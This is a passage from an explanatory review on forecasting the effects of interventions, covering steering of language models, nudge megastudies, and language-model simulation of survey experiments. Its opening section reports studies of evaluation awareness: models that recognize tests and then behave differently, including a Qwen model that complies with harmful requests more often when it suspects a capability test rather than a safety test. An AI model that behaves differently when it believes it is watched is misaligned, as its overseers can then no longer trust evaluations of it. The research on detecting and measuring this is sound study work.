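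This suggests the best reply to the claim that understanding is unnecessary. The researchers could change the model's behavior with only partial understanding, but they wanted to learn how the model would act if it thought a situation was real, and for that they had to know what the steering had changed. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that it is hard to tell a loss of test awareness from a side effect of the intervention.

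Later work makes that difficulty look larger. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined the written reasoning of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, with 500 responses sampled for each. The model complied 57.3% of the time when its reasoning raised the possibility of a test of its abilities, but only 25.2% of the time when it raised the possibility of a safety test. Among responses that mentioned a test, steering toward test awareness raised the share mentioning only abilities from 28.9% to 57.0% and lowered the share mentioning only safety from 43.9% to 19.4%. A single figure for how far an intervention suppresses "test awareness" can therefore hide quite different changes in behavior. The paper also cites a reproduction by Read and colleagues in which unrelated directions had as much effect as those chosen to suppress test awareness, unlike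 in Anthropic's experiment.

It isn't even clear how much recognizing a test generally affects a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that recognizing a test had little causal effect on the benchmark results of open-weight reasoning models, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

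*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticizing Google DeepMind's approach, draws a different lesson from such successes. It treats understanding a model and improving a metric as separate measures of progress, and warns that researchers who try to track both will end up tracking only the metric. Forecasts could help distinguish the two. Finding a direction that works among 14 candidates shows that researchers can intervene successfully, but predicting which of the 14 would work would have been better evidence that they understood the model.

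### Forecasts from base rates and surface patterns

Even that evidence would be ambiguous, because a forecaster can be right without understanding the mechanism. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, raises this in a commentary on work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on people. GPT-4 was often good at telling which messages would have larger effects, but it estimated the effects at about twice their real size. Bickley warns that such forecasts may come from sophisticated pattern-matching and can encourage what Messeri and Crockett call "illusions of understanding", in which people think they understand more than they do.

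GPT-4's overestimates are weak evidence for this warning. Someone who knows exactly why a message persuades people can still overestimate how well it works, and halving all of GPT-4's estimates would largely correct their size without adding any understanding. The more serious problem is that an accuracy score doesn't show where the accuracy came from.

One way to find out is to give the same forecaster an explanation and see whether its forecasts improve. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, did this for changes to machine-learning experiments, such as stronger regularization (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise) or more detailed descriptions of molecules. A language model wrote an explanation of what a planned change would do. A forecaster, also a language model, then predicted the result from one of three sets of information:

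- a description of the experiment and the planned change
- the same description with the explanation written for that experiment (the matched explanation)
- the same description with an explanation written for another experiment (the donor explanation)

The researchers compared the errors in two ways:

gain over description = error with description alone − error with matched explanation

gain over donor = error with donor explanation − error with matched explanation

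The forecaster can use base rates in all three conditions, so any accuracy it gets from them should largely cancel out. A positive gain over the description means that the explanation improved the forecast, and a positive gain over the donor means that the improvement came from the explanation's details about this particular experiment rather than from having some explanation in the prompt.

The study covered 336 cases: 120 artificial learning problems, 72 predicting whether chemicals are active in toxicity tests, and 144 using various public datasets. Ning and colleagues collected the forecasts before anyone looked at the outcomes. In the toxicity experiments, where forecasters predicted a change in AUROC, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matched explanation and 0.0202 with the donor explanation. The error was lowest with the wrong explanation, but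 the differences are negligible.

The explanations made the forecaster more consistent, but its errors were as large as before. When it made the same toxicity forecast twice, its two answers differed by 64.5% less with a matched explanation than without one, and by 59.1% less with a donor explanation. Someone who saw only the forecasts might mistake this consistency for knowledge.

Base rates also accounted for nearly all the success in predicting direction. In the artificial problems, 109 of the 111 explicit predictions about direction were that the change would improve the result. Of the 111 predictions, 65 were right, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 64 times.

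Only on the artificial problems was there any hint that the matched explanation helped. On one performance measure, the average error was 0.191 with the matched explanation, 0.227 with the description alone and 0.241 with the donor explanation. Chance could easily explain the improvement over the description, but not the improvement over the donor explanation. The forecaster also gave a range for each result that was meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. With matched explanations, these ranges became more than nine times as wide but contained the true value only 51% of the time, up from 49%.

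The study has weaknesses that could hide a benefit from the explanations. In the toxicity experiments and the public datasets, the donor explanation came from a second run of the same change on the same task, so most of its content could apply to both runs. On the public datasets, more than half of the explanations reached the forecaster as empty forms because a program had failed to extract anything from them. A follow-up that supplied the full text of all 144 explanations still found no gain in accuracy.

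Ning and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster could use a good explanation. They created 40 problems, some with a straight-line relationship and some with a curved one, and asked the forecaster to predict how much adding squared terms would change a model's accuracy. The terms raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on the curved problems and lowered it by 1.1 points on the straight-line ones. The forecaster's average error was 6.39 points when it had only the problem description. Adding a true note about the shape of the relationship cut the error to 3.80 points, while a false note raised it to 8.15.

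This is the best reply to the objection about base rates. Knowing the mechanism can improve a forecast, and comparing the same forecaster with and without an explanation can detect the improvement. But the researchers wrote those notes themselves, knowing they contained the decisive fact. The explanations the language model wrote on its own had no confirmed benefit. Mayne and colleagues, however, found gains when models explained their own answers. Writing an explanation that helps predict one's own related answers may be easier than writing one that helps predict an experiment's result.

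### When a better estimate leads to a worse choice

A forecaster who understands the mechanism can still give bad advice by forecasting the wrong quantity. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". The model should continue with "Bob", and earlier research had identified 13 components involved in this task, called attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Each intervention disabled a chosen set of these heads, and its effect was the drop in the model's preference for "Bob" over "Alice".

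The task was to choose one set of heads that would lower this preference by a specified amount, such as 1 unit, on every sentence. The loss was the average distance from the target:

loss = average of |effect on a sentence − target|

A forecast of the average effect can be misleading. In an invented example, the target is 1 and there are two possible interventions. Intervention A lowers the preference by 0.8 on every sentence. Intervention B has no effect on half the sentences and lowers the preference by 2 on the other half.

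| | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| True average effect | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accurate estimator's forecast | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Poor estimator's forecast | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Actual loss | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The accurate estimator gets both averages exactly right and chooses B because its average matches the target, but B misses the target by 1 on every sentence. The poor estimator is wrong by 0.3 on average and chooses A, which has a fifth of B's loss.

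Erramilli shows that the loss is always the sum of two parts:

loss = |average effect − target| + a penalty for variation between sentences

The penalty is zero for A and 1 for B. A forecast of the average contains no information about it.

In the GPT-2 experiment, a simple estimator added up the separate effects of the heads, while a more accurate one allowed for interactions between groups of heads. Both learned from measurements of 160 sets of heads and then made forecasts for 320 new sets. The more accurate estimator reduced the average error from 0.486 to 0.395. Yet the sets it chose had an average loss of 1.015, compared with 1.016 for the simple estimator's choices. Its choices came closer to the target on average but varied more from sentence to sentence, and the two effects canceled out. Even someone who knew every average exactly would have found the best set in only 3 of 30 choices.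 Disabling no heads would have given a loss of 1.0, slightly better than either estimator's choices.

So in the experiment, a considerable gain in accuracy had almost no practical value. This result was less extreme than the one in the example, where the better estimator does worse. The remedy was to forecast the loss itself. In a later test with a target of 1, an estimator trained to do this chose sets with a loss of 0.891, 18.5% below the 1.093 of an estimator that used the same information to forecast average effects. Disabling nothing gave a loss of 1.0. With a target of 0.5, however, the same approach did 46% worse than disabling nothing.

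Forecasting the loss also helped on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, in a task where the model had to recall which color went with a letter earlier in the prompt. The loss fell by 8.9%, from 0.955 to 0.870. Allowing for interactions again cut the error in forecasts of average effects, from 0.121 to 0.040. But every method for choosing an intervention on Qwen allowed for interactions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more accurate forecasts would have led to better choices.

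How far this applies to unwanted behaviors depends on the developer's goal. A developer who only wants the lowest average rate can ignore variation between prompts, so a perfect forecast of the averages always identifies the best intervention. Variation matters when an intervention can overcorrect. Anthropic found that exaggerating the changes late training had made to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it blunter, and suggested that reducing flattery too much might make a model rude. An intervention that leaves half of a model's answers flattering and makes the other half rude might look ideal on average.

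Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In another of Erramilli's tests, a monitor could block or send for review only 20% of requests. One monitor separated authorized from unauthorized requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but scored unauthorized deletions no higher than unauthorized file reads. Weighting its scores by severity lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but reduced the harm from its mistakes by about a third.

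Better forecasts do lead to better choices when they predict the quantity that matters for the choice. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* aimed to find the most influential of 32 combined edits. With more accurate predictions, the selected edits captured 93.1% of the available effect on a Qwen model, up from 84.3%, and 97.5% on a Gemma model, up from 93.5%.

### Predicting behavior and controlling it

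Similarly, the direction in a model's activations that best predicts a behavior can differ from the direction that best changes it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call this the predict/control discrepancy in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* and cite several earlier papers that report it. A simple explanation is that a probe can detect something that accompanies the behavior without causing it, so intervening on what the probe detects doesn't change the behavior.

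Wattenberg and Viégas propose a further explanation using a hypothetical model that is trying to keep track of toxic language. Suppose one layer adds information about the previous word to the activation for each word:

new activation = current word + A × previous word

Here A is a matrix that rotates the previous word's information into a different direction, which keeps it separate from the current word's. If v is the direction for toxicity, the model represents toxicity in the current word as v and in the previous word as Av. If a researcher trains a probe on the last word of each prompt, and that word is always harmless, like "the", the probe will find only Av. It may predict toxic output well. But if the model relies more on v to predict the next word, subtracting Av will do little to prevent toxic output. An effective intervention would have to subtract the right amount of both. Wattenberg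 and Viégas describe this account as speculative.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiments show a gap in the opposite direction. Steering with some autoencoder features changed the model's behavior. Anthropic also tested whether four of the features it had used for steering could predict misbehavior in 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, these four features separated good behavior from bad only slightly better than chance.

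The discrepancy is a problem for anyone who judges understanding by how well a tool predicts a model's behavior without intervention. It is less of a problem for forecasts of interventions, because a forecaster who relied on the toxicity probe would predict a large effect from subtracting Av, and the experiment would show that the prediction was wrong. Bhalla and colleagues cite the discrepancy as one of their reasons for testing interpretability methods by intervening on models, and suggest that probes did poorly in their tests because the probes had learned spurious correlations.

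## How well behavioral scientists forecast the effects of nudges

The toxicity probe is a thought experiment, but researchers have recorded tens of thousands of forecasts about interventions on people and measured many of the effects. The results vary across four studies, which cover gym visits, flu vaccinations, trials by government nudge units (teams that design and test nudges), and a tedious typing task.

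### Gym visits

In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tried to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists working in small teams designed four-week programs of messages, reminders and small rewards. About 45% of the programs produced a statistically significant increase in weekly gym visits, ranging from 9% to 27%. The most successful program paid members a bonus for coming back after a missed workout. The bonus was worth $0.09, according to Milkman's slides, *High-Throughput Experimentation and Experimental Design Innovations*. Only 8% of the programs had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

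Public health academics, lay people and practitioners from behavioral science companies all forecast much larger effects than were measured. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes the paper's finding that the forecasts were "9.1 times too optimistic". The paper found "no robust correlations" between the forecasts and the measured effects, so the forecasters were also wrong about which programs would work best.

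### Flu vaccinations

*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients in the autumn of 2020 to get one of 22 text reminders or no message. Among patients who got no message, 29.4% had a flu shot at a Walmart pharmacy by the end of December. The reminders raised that share by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The most effective reminder raised it by 2.9 points. It consisted of two texts sent three days apart, and the second said that a flu shot was "waiting for you".

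The forecasters were lay people and 24 professors and graduate students, most of them at leading business schools. Jason Collins (2022) reports in *Megastudy scepticism*, a blog post critical of such experiments, that the scientists had contributed messages to the study. Their forecasts still did not correlate with the results. The lay people's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results and were about right on the average increase. Neither group expected the "waiting for you" message to be the most effective.

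### Trials by nudge units

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected 126 separate trials from two of the largest nudge units in the United States. Each trial measured how many more people did something, such as take up a program, when nudged. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 behavioral scientists from universities, non-profits, government agencies and nudge units to forecast the nudges' effects in 14 randomly chosen trials.

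The forecasters expected an average gain of 4.98 percentage points. Bowen puts the actual average at 1.61 points, and Milkman puts it at 1.39 for the nudge units. The difference between these estimates is small compared with the forecasters' error.

### Effort at a typing task

DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a very different experiment, in which online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. The instructions for its 18 versions differed by little more than a paragraph. In some versions, workers earned money for their points. In others, they received the money two weeks later, earned it for the Red Cross, or saw how they compared with other people.

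The researchers showed academic economists the average scores for three versions, which paid nothing, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points. The economists then forecast the scores for the other 15 versions. Of 314 economists contacted, 208 gave a complete set of forecasts.

The economists were often wrong about particular psychological effects. For example, workers who were paid 1 cent per 100 points scored 2,029 points on average. Delaying the payment by two weeks lowered this by 25 points, while the economists expected a drop of 71. Across all the treatments, however, the average of the economists' forecasts was very informative. DellaVigna and Pope report in *Predicting experimental results* that it was more accurate than the forecasts of nearly every individual economist.

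### Bowen's comparison with simple rules

Bowen reanalyzed the forecasts of 640 forecasters from these four studies and the study of repeated psychology experiments. For the three sets of nudges, the simple rule was the null forecast. The table gives the mean squared error for individual forecasters, and for the gym study it includes only the 90 practitioners. Gym effects are in extra visits per week, and the others are in percentage points.

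| Study | Average forecast | Actual average | Forecasters' squared error | Null forecast's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu messages | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Nudge-unit trials | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

A forecast of no effect was much more accurate than the forecasters' own predictions in all three comparisons. In the gym study, the practitioners expected the average program to add two and a half visits a week, but it added about one every six weeks. They overestimated the effects of all 53 programs.

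The effort study needed a different rule, because a forecast of zero points would have been absurd. Bowen drew straight lines between the three scores that the economists had seen and read off a forecast for each remaining version from the amount it paid. This rule ignores psychology, so a delayed payment counts the same as an immediate one. Bowen tested the rule under two assumptions, first that workers cared as much about earning money for the Red Cross as for themselves, and then that they didn't care about the Red Cross at all. The rule's squared error was 34,639 under the first assumption (a typical error of about 186 points) and 49,865 under the second. The economists' squared error was 49,884 (about 223 points). Chance could explain both differences, so the economists roughly tied with the rule.

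Bowen also found that the economists overestimated psychological effects by an average of 67 points, but Collins describes the same economists as roughly accurate about nudges. Both descriptions are fair, since 67 points is a large error for an effect of 25 points but only about 3% of a typical score.

### Checking the figures for gym visits and flu shots

The published figures for the gym study seem hard to reconcile. If the forecasts were 9.1 times too high and the average effect was 0.17 visits, the forecasters expected about 1.5 extra visits a week. But the practitioners' average in Bowen's analysis is 2.5, and the combined averages that Collins lists for nine of the programs range from 2.8 to 3.7.

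These numbers may be larger because the practitioners were forecasting total visits, including the 1.48 a week that members of the control group made anyway. If so, they expected only about one extra visit, and their squared error would fall from 6.02 to about 1.3. That is still more than 40 times the null forecast's error, so Bowen's conclusion about the gym study holds either way.

The flu figures are harder to reconcile. Bowen says the scientists expected 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people, more than twice the true number. Collins says they underestimated the increase by about 25%, which implies a forecast of about 1.5.

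A few extreme forecasts could account for the difference. In a hypothetical case, if 21 of the 24 scientists had forecast an increase of 1.5 points and the other three had forecast 25, the average would be 4.4 and the squared error about 66, very close to Bowen's results. The typical forecast would be 25% too low. Bowen's estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 15 to 185 for the squared error. The flu result is therefore weak evidence that behavioral scientists in general expect too much from text messages.

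### When the null forecast wins and the interventions work

All 22 flu messages raised vaccination rates, so the null forecast, which predicts no effect, was wrong every time about whether a message worked. It still had a lower squared error than people's forecasts because it was off only by the size of each effect, while people can overestimate an effect by much more than that.

Suppose a forecaster gives the same number, c, for every intervention, and the true effects average m. Then

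forecaster's squared error = (c − m)² + variance of the true effects

null forecast's squared error = m² + variance of the true effects

A forecaster who gives the same answer for every intervention beats the null forecast, which predicts no effect, whenever that answer is between zero and twice the average true effect. For the flu messages, a forecaster who answered 4 points every time would have beaten the null forecast, but one who answered 4.5 would have done worse. Forecasters who expect more than double the true effect therefore do worse than the null forecast, even when they are right that the interventions help.

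Underestimating the effect would have led to a worse decision than overestimating it. A pharmacy chain that believed the forecast of no effect would have sent no messages, and about 2,000 fewer of every 100,000 patients would have been vaccinated. If it had instead believed a forecast of a 4.5-point increase, it would have gained fewer vaccinations than it expected, but sending the texts would still have been the right decision because they cost almost nothing.

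In other cases, overestimating a nudge's effect causes bad decisions. Bowen cites an experiment by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein in which policymakers were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge. Telling them how little the nudge would achieve increased their support for the tax.

### Pooled forecasts

Bowen scored each forecaster separately, and pooling the forecasts would have lowered the errors. In the effort study, DellaVigna and Pope found that the average forecast of just five economists was much more accurate than a single economist's forecast.

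But averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, so the pooled forecast's squared error can't fall below the square of the average overestimate. Bowen's figures imply a floor of 5.4 for the gym programs, 5.8 for the flu messages and 11.4 for the nudge-unit trials. The null forecast's scores were lower, at 0.03, 4.80 and 7.48. Averaging therefore would not have beaten the null forecast in any of the studies, though the flu comparison is close and very uncertain.

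The median, or middle forecast, might have done better because extreme answers have little effect on it. In the invented flu example, the median is 1.5 points and has a squared error below 1, compared with 4.80 for the null forecast. Whether the scientists' group forecast is less accurate than the null forecast can therefore depend on how one combines their answers.

Pooled forecasts have a mixed record at ranking interventions, which the null forecast can't do. The forecasts for the gym programs and the scientists' forecasts for the flu messages were no better than chance at ranking. The lay people's forecasts for the flu messages and the economists' forecasts in the effort study did much better.

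Some of this variation probably comes from how the researchers asked for forecasts. In the gym study, each forecaster estimated the effects of only three programs, so each program had an average of five forecasts from practitioners, nine from academics and 17 from lay people. Hardly anyone could compare similar programs. Collins points out, for example, that the forecasters expected more from a program that paid 725 Amazon points (worth $0.52) for a planned visit than from one that paid 300 points (worth $1.08). They may have compared the points without noticing the dollar values.

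The flu forecasters, by contrast, estimated the vaccination rate for all 22 messages and the control group. The economists in the effort study also saw three actual results first, which gave them a scale for estimating the rest. Direct comparisons don't guarantee a good ranking, since the scientists, and only they, did badly on the flu messages. But the gym study's design made it hard for its forecasters to show what they knew.

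The broadest evidence is more favorable to pooled forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted on a public prediction platform between 2020 and 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters again overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. The projects covered many different interventions, and strong and weak ones may be easier to tell apart in such a varied set than among 22 similar text messages.

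Forecasters can still be badly wrong about a single intervention that looks promising. In a later megastudy with more than 3.6 million pharmacy patients, researchers offered some people a free ride to get a COVID-19 booster. This is more than a nudge because it removes a real cost. Milkman reports that both experts and lay people expected the free ride to work best. It had no measurable benefit beyond that of a reminder, according to *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*.

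### The winner's curse

Failing to predict which intervention will come first in a megastudy is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because the top result is partly luck. Each measured effect is the true effect plus some sampling error, so the largest of many measured effects tends to be one with a positive error. If researchers tested the same intervention again, it would probably do less well. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

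Luck could account for much of the spread in the gym study's results. Each program had only about 1,000 members. From the sample sizes, Collins calculates that the study could reliably detect a difference between two programs only if it was about 0.32 visits a week or more, which implies a typical error of roughly 0.07 visits in each program's average. If all 53 programs had truly added 0.17 visits a week, errors of that size would still have made the luckiest program appear to add about 0.33 and the unluckiest about 0.01. The actual estimates ranged from −0.03 to 0.40. The study couldn't statistically distinguish even the top program from more than half of the others.

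Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, recommend adjusting the winner's effect downward. A common way to do this is to move each measured effect toward the average of them all:

adjusted effect = average + k × (measured effect − average)

Here k is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between the interventions rather than sampling error. If k is 1, the measurements are exact and need no adjustment. If k is 0, the interventions are all equally good and their ranking is due to chance. Duckworth and Milkman suggest the James–Stein procedure, which estimates the amount of adjustment from the data.

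The correction was small for the flu messages, each of which went to nearly 30,000 people. It reduced the best message's effect from 2.9 points to 2.7, according to The Communication Initiative's summary, which has the same title as the paper. This corresponds to a k of roughly 0.8. The second-best message also said that a shot was waiting, and two other studies supported similar wording, which is further evidence that the best message's success was more than luck.

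Sampling error also limits how well anyone can appear to forecast a ranking. Someone who knew every true effect exactly would have an expected correlation with the measured effects of about

highest correlation = √k

This is about 0.9 when k is 0.8, but only 0.5 when k is 0.25. So the lack of correlation between the flu scientists' forecasts and the measured effects is fairly good evidence that they couldn't rank the messages. The same result in the gym study is much weaker evidence, because the measured ranking was unreliable and the pooled forecasts came from few people.

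The forecasters' errors in predicting the size of the effects were far larger than sampling error can explain. Bowen's method allows for sampling error in the results, and it shows that the best possible forecast would have had a squared error of about 0.1 for the flu messages and close to zero for the gym programs. The forecasters scored 64.24 and 6.02.

The winner's curse applies to forecasts as well as to measurements. A developer who picks the intervention with the highest forecast will tend to pick one that the forecaster overrated. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes how choosing whatever a predictive model rates most highly exploits the model's mistakes, even when the model is accurate overall. The usual protection is to choose an intervention using one part of the data and measure its effect on another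 part. This gives an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen intervention works, but it doesn't improve the choice.

How much a developer loses by choosing wrongly also matters. In both the flu and booster studies, someone who knew that reminders work, but not which one works best, could get most of the benefit. Picking one of the 22 flu messages at random gave an expected gain of 2.0 points, compared with about 2.7 for the best message. In the booster study, a standard reminder that followed established advice achieved about 80% of the benefit of the best intervention.

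### What experience changes

The nudge-unit study offers the most direct evidence on whether experience improves forecasts of size. Bowen divided the forecasters by how many nudge trials they had run:

| Trials run | Average overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.64 |
| One to five | 2.85 |
| More than five | 2.20 |

More experienced forecasters overestimated the effects less, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Even the most experienced forecasters expected more than twice the true average effect. In Collins's more favorable account of the original study, academics overestimated the effects but practitioners did not. The two analyses group the forecasters differently and may also summarize the forecasts differently.

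Behavioral scientists may overestimate the effects of nudges partly because they rely on published studies, and journals prefer to publish interventions that worked. People who have run many trials have also seen the failures that journals leave out. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that the academic literature overstates the effects of nudges by a factor of six. If nudge units typically achieve about 1.4 percentage points, the published average would be around 8. A forecaster who suspected this and cut the figure to 5 would still be far too high.

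Bowen suggests other reasons. People who doubt that nudges work may be less likely to enter the field, and those who enter it want their work to matter. Forecasters may also focus on the intervention and forget everything else that affects behavior. For example, one gym program told members they were "gritty", but their work schedules, their moods and the weather still affected whether they went over the next four weeks.

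Seniority and specialist knowledge have helped even less than practical experience. In the effort study, no measure of expertise was associated with greater accuracy, and full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the relevant field made no difference. Forecasters who were more confident in their answers were less accurate.

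DellaVigna and Vivalt nonetheless found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, and they identified a group of "superforecasters". A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly also did better than average, though repeat forecasters in general did not. Someone's past forecasts may therefore be a better guide to their accuracy than their job title.

Bowen advises forecasters to start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case, as the best political forecasters do. For nudges, Bowen would start from an effect of zero. Starting from zero helps guard against overestimating, but the flu messages show its limits. A better starting point for a text reminder would be the average effect of earlier text reminders, if someone has measured it in large trials that reported every result.

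### Forecasts of novices' success in a laboratory

A recent study tested similar forecasting skills on a question about AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use several language models from the summer of 2025. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

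The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts before the results were in. Its forecasters were 30 superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
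|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so the experiment provided no evidence that the language models helped.

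The superforecasters were much closer than the virologists on both success rates, but the groups were small and the differences between their forecasts could be due to chance. The two groups differed less on the effect of AI help, which is the difference between the two success rates. The superforecasters' median forecasts for the two conditions differed by 8 percentage points in favor of AI help and the virologists' by 10, while the measured difference was −1.4. The virologists' larger errors on the success rates came mostly from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI.

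## How well language models forecast the effects of interventions on people

Behavioral scientists have found it hard to forecast how much an intervention will change what people say or do, and which of several interventions will change it most. Researchers have tried language models on both questions because a model can produce thousands of forecasts in a day and its training text contains more social science than anyone could read.

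### Simulating respondents or asking for the effect

One method uses the model as a stand-in for the participants. In the prompt, researchers describe a person, such as a 42-year-old conservative woman who lives in a city, present the message from one condition of the experiment, and ask the survey question. They repeat this for many different people in every condition and compare the average answers between conditions.

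In the other method, which leaves out the participants, researchers give the model the plan of the experiment and ask it to estimate the size of the effect, often with a range.

A simulation can get the effect right even when the simulated answers are wrong, because an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out:

error in the effect = error with the message − error without it

Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 30% to 32%. If 50% of a language model's simulated people support the policy without the message and 52% support it with the message, the model is 20 points off on both rates but correctly forecasts the 2-point effect. A model that predicts 31% support in both conditions is only one point off on each rate, but it forecasts no effect.

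*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that more realistic simulated answers didn't reliably come with more accurate estimates of effects. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it hadn't been trained on, their best model matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than it had before fine-tuning. This gain in realism may or may not carry over to forecasts of effects.

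Simulating more people doesn't remove the model's errors. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which 45% of real people would say yes to a question, but 50% of the model's simulated people do. A 95% confidence interval from 100 simulated answers contains the true figure about 81% of the time. With 1,000 answers, that falls to 11%, because the interval narrows around 50% instead of 45%.

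A direct forecast provides no individual answers to inspect, but it lets the model draw on reports of similar experiments in its training text, including how small their effects usually were. A simulation makes little use of these base rates, which may be one reason simulated effects are often too large.

### Survey experiments and megastudies

The best-known test of simulation is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They then used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in each condition.

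The correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the measured effects was 0.85 (cited in Hou and Wang's review), and pooled human forecasts were about as accurate. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had reported much the same for a single large study of emotions and gender, with correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In the *Nature* study, as Bickley points out, averaging the model's forecasts with people's gave better results than either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes.

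Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, where the correlation between its forecasts and the actual effects was only 0.39. Pooled forecasts from experts did about equally well, which suggests that the megastudies were harder for anyone to forecast.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each forecast is the true effect plus an unrelated random error, then

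correlation = S ÷ √(S² + E²)

where S is the typical spread of the effects and E is the typical size of the error. A correlation of 0.85 means that the errors are about 0.6 times as large as the spread. If the errors stay the same size but the spread shrinks to about a quarter, the correlation drops to 0.39. A megastudy does shrink the spread, as with the 22 similar flu messages, and sampling error blurs the small differences that remain.

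Survey experiments and megastudies also often measure different outcomes. In a survey experiment, people read a text and answer a question right away, and a model can imitate both steps. Many megastudies measure what people do days or weeks later, such as going to the gym, and a prompt contains little about what else will happen to them in the meantime.

### Correcting exaggerated forecasts

GPT-4's forecasts for the survey experiments were about twice too large. Researchers can correct this if they have some measured results to compare with the forecasts. They fit a straight line through zero,

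measured effect ≈ slope × forecast

and multiply new forecasts by the slope. Here is an invented example with four messages, with effects in percentage points.

| Message | Forecast | True effect | Forecast × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean squared error | 8.75 | | 1.25 |

The best-fitting slope is the sum of each forecast times its effect, divided by the sum of the squared forecasts, which is 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5. Halving the forecasts cuts the mean squared error from 8.75 to 1.25. The correlation stays at 0.87, and the halved forecasts still wrongly rank B above A.

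The null forecast also scores 8.75 in this example. Raw forecasts always tie with the null forecast when the slope is one half, and beat it when the slope is higher. Hou and Wang report a slope of 0.56 for GPT-4, so its raw forecasts only narrowly beat the null forecast despite their high correlation.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, measured how much the correction helps. They reanalyzed 156 comparisons from the survey archive for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. The mean squared error of GPT-4's forecasts was 10% below that of the null forecast before rescaling and 66% below it after. They estimated the slope for each study from the other studies, so no study's results were used to correct its own forecasts.

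They also show that a null forecast can look like a good simulation. They counted a forecast as a match if they were statistically confident that it was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. (Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary, puts effects from different surveys on one scale.) GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects, but the null forecast matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. The 16 effects that GPT-4 matched and the null forecast didn't are better evidence for GPT-4, because an equally noisy simulation that ignored the messages would be expected to produce only one or two such matches.

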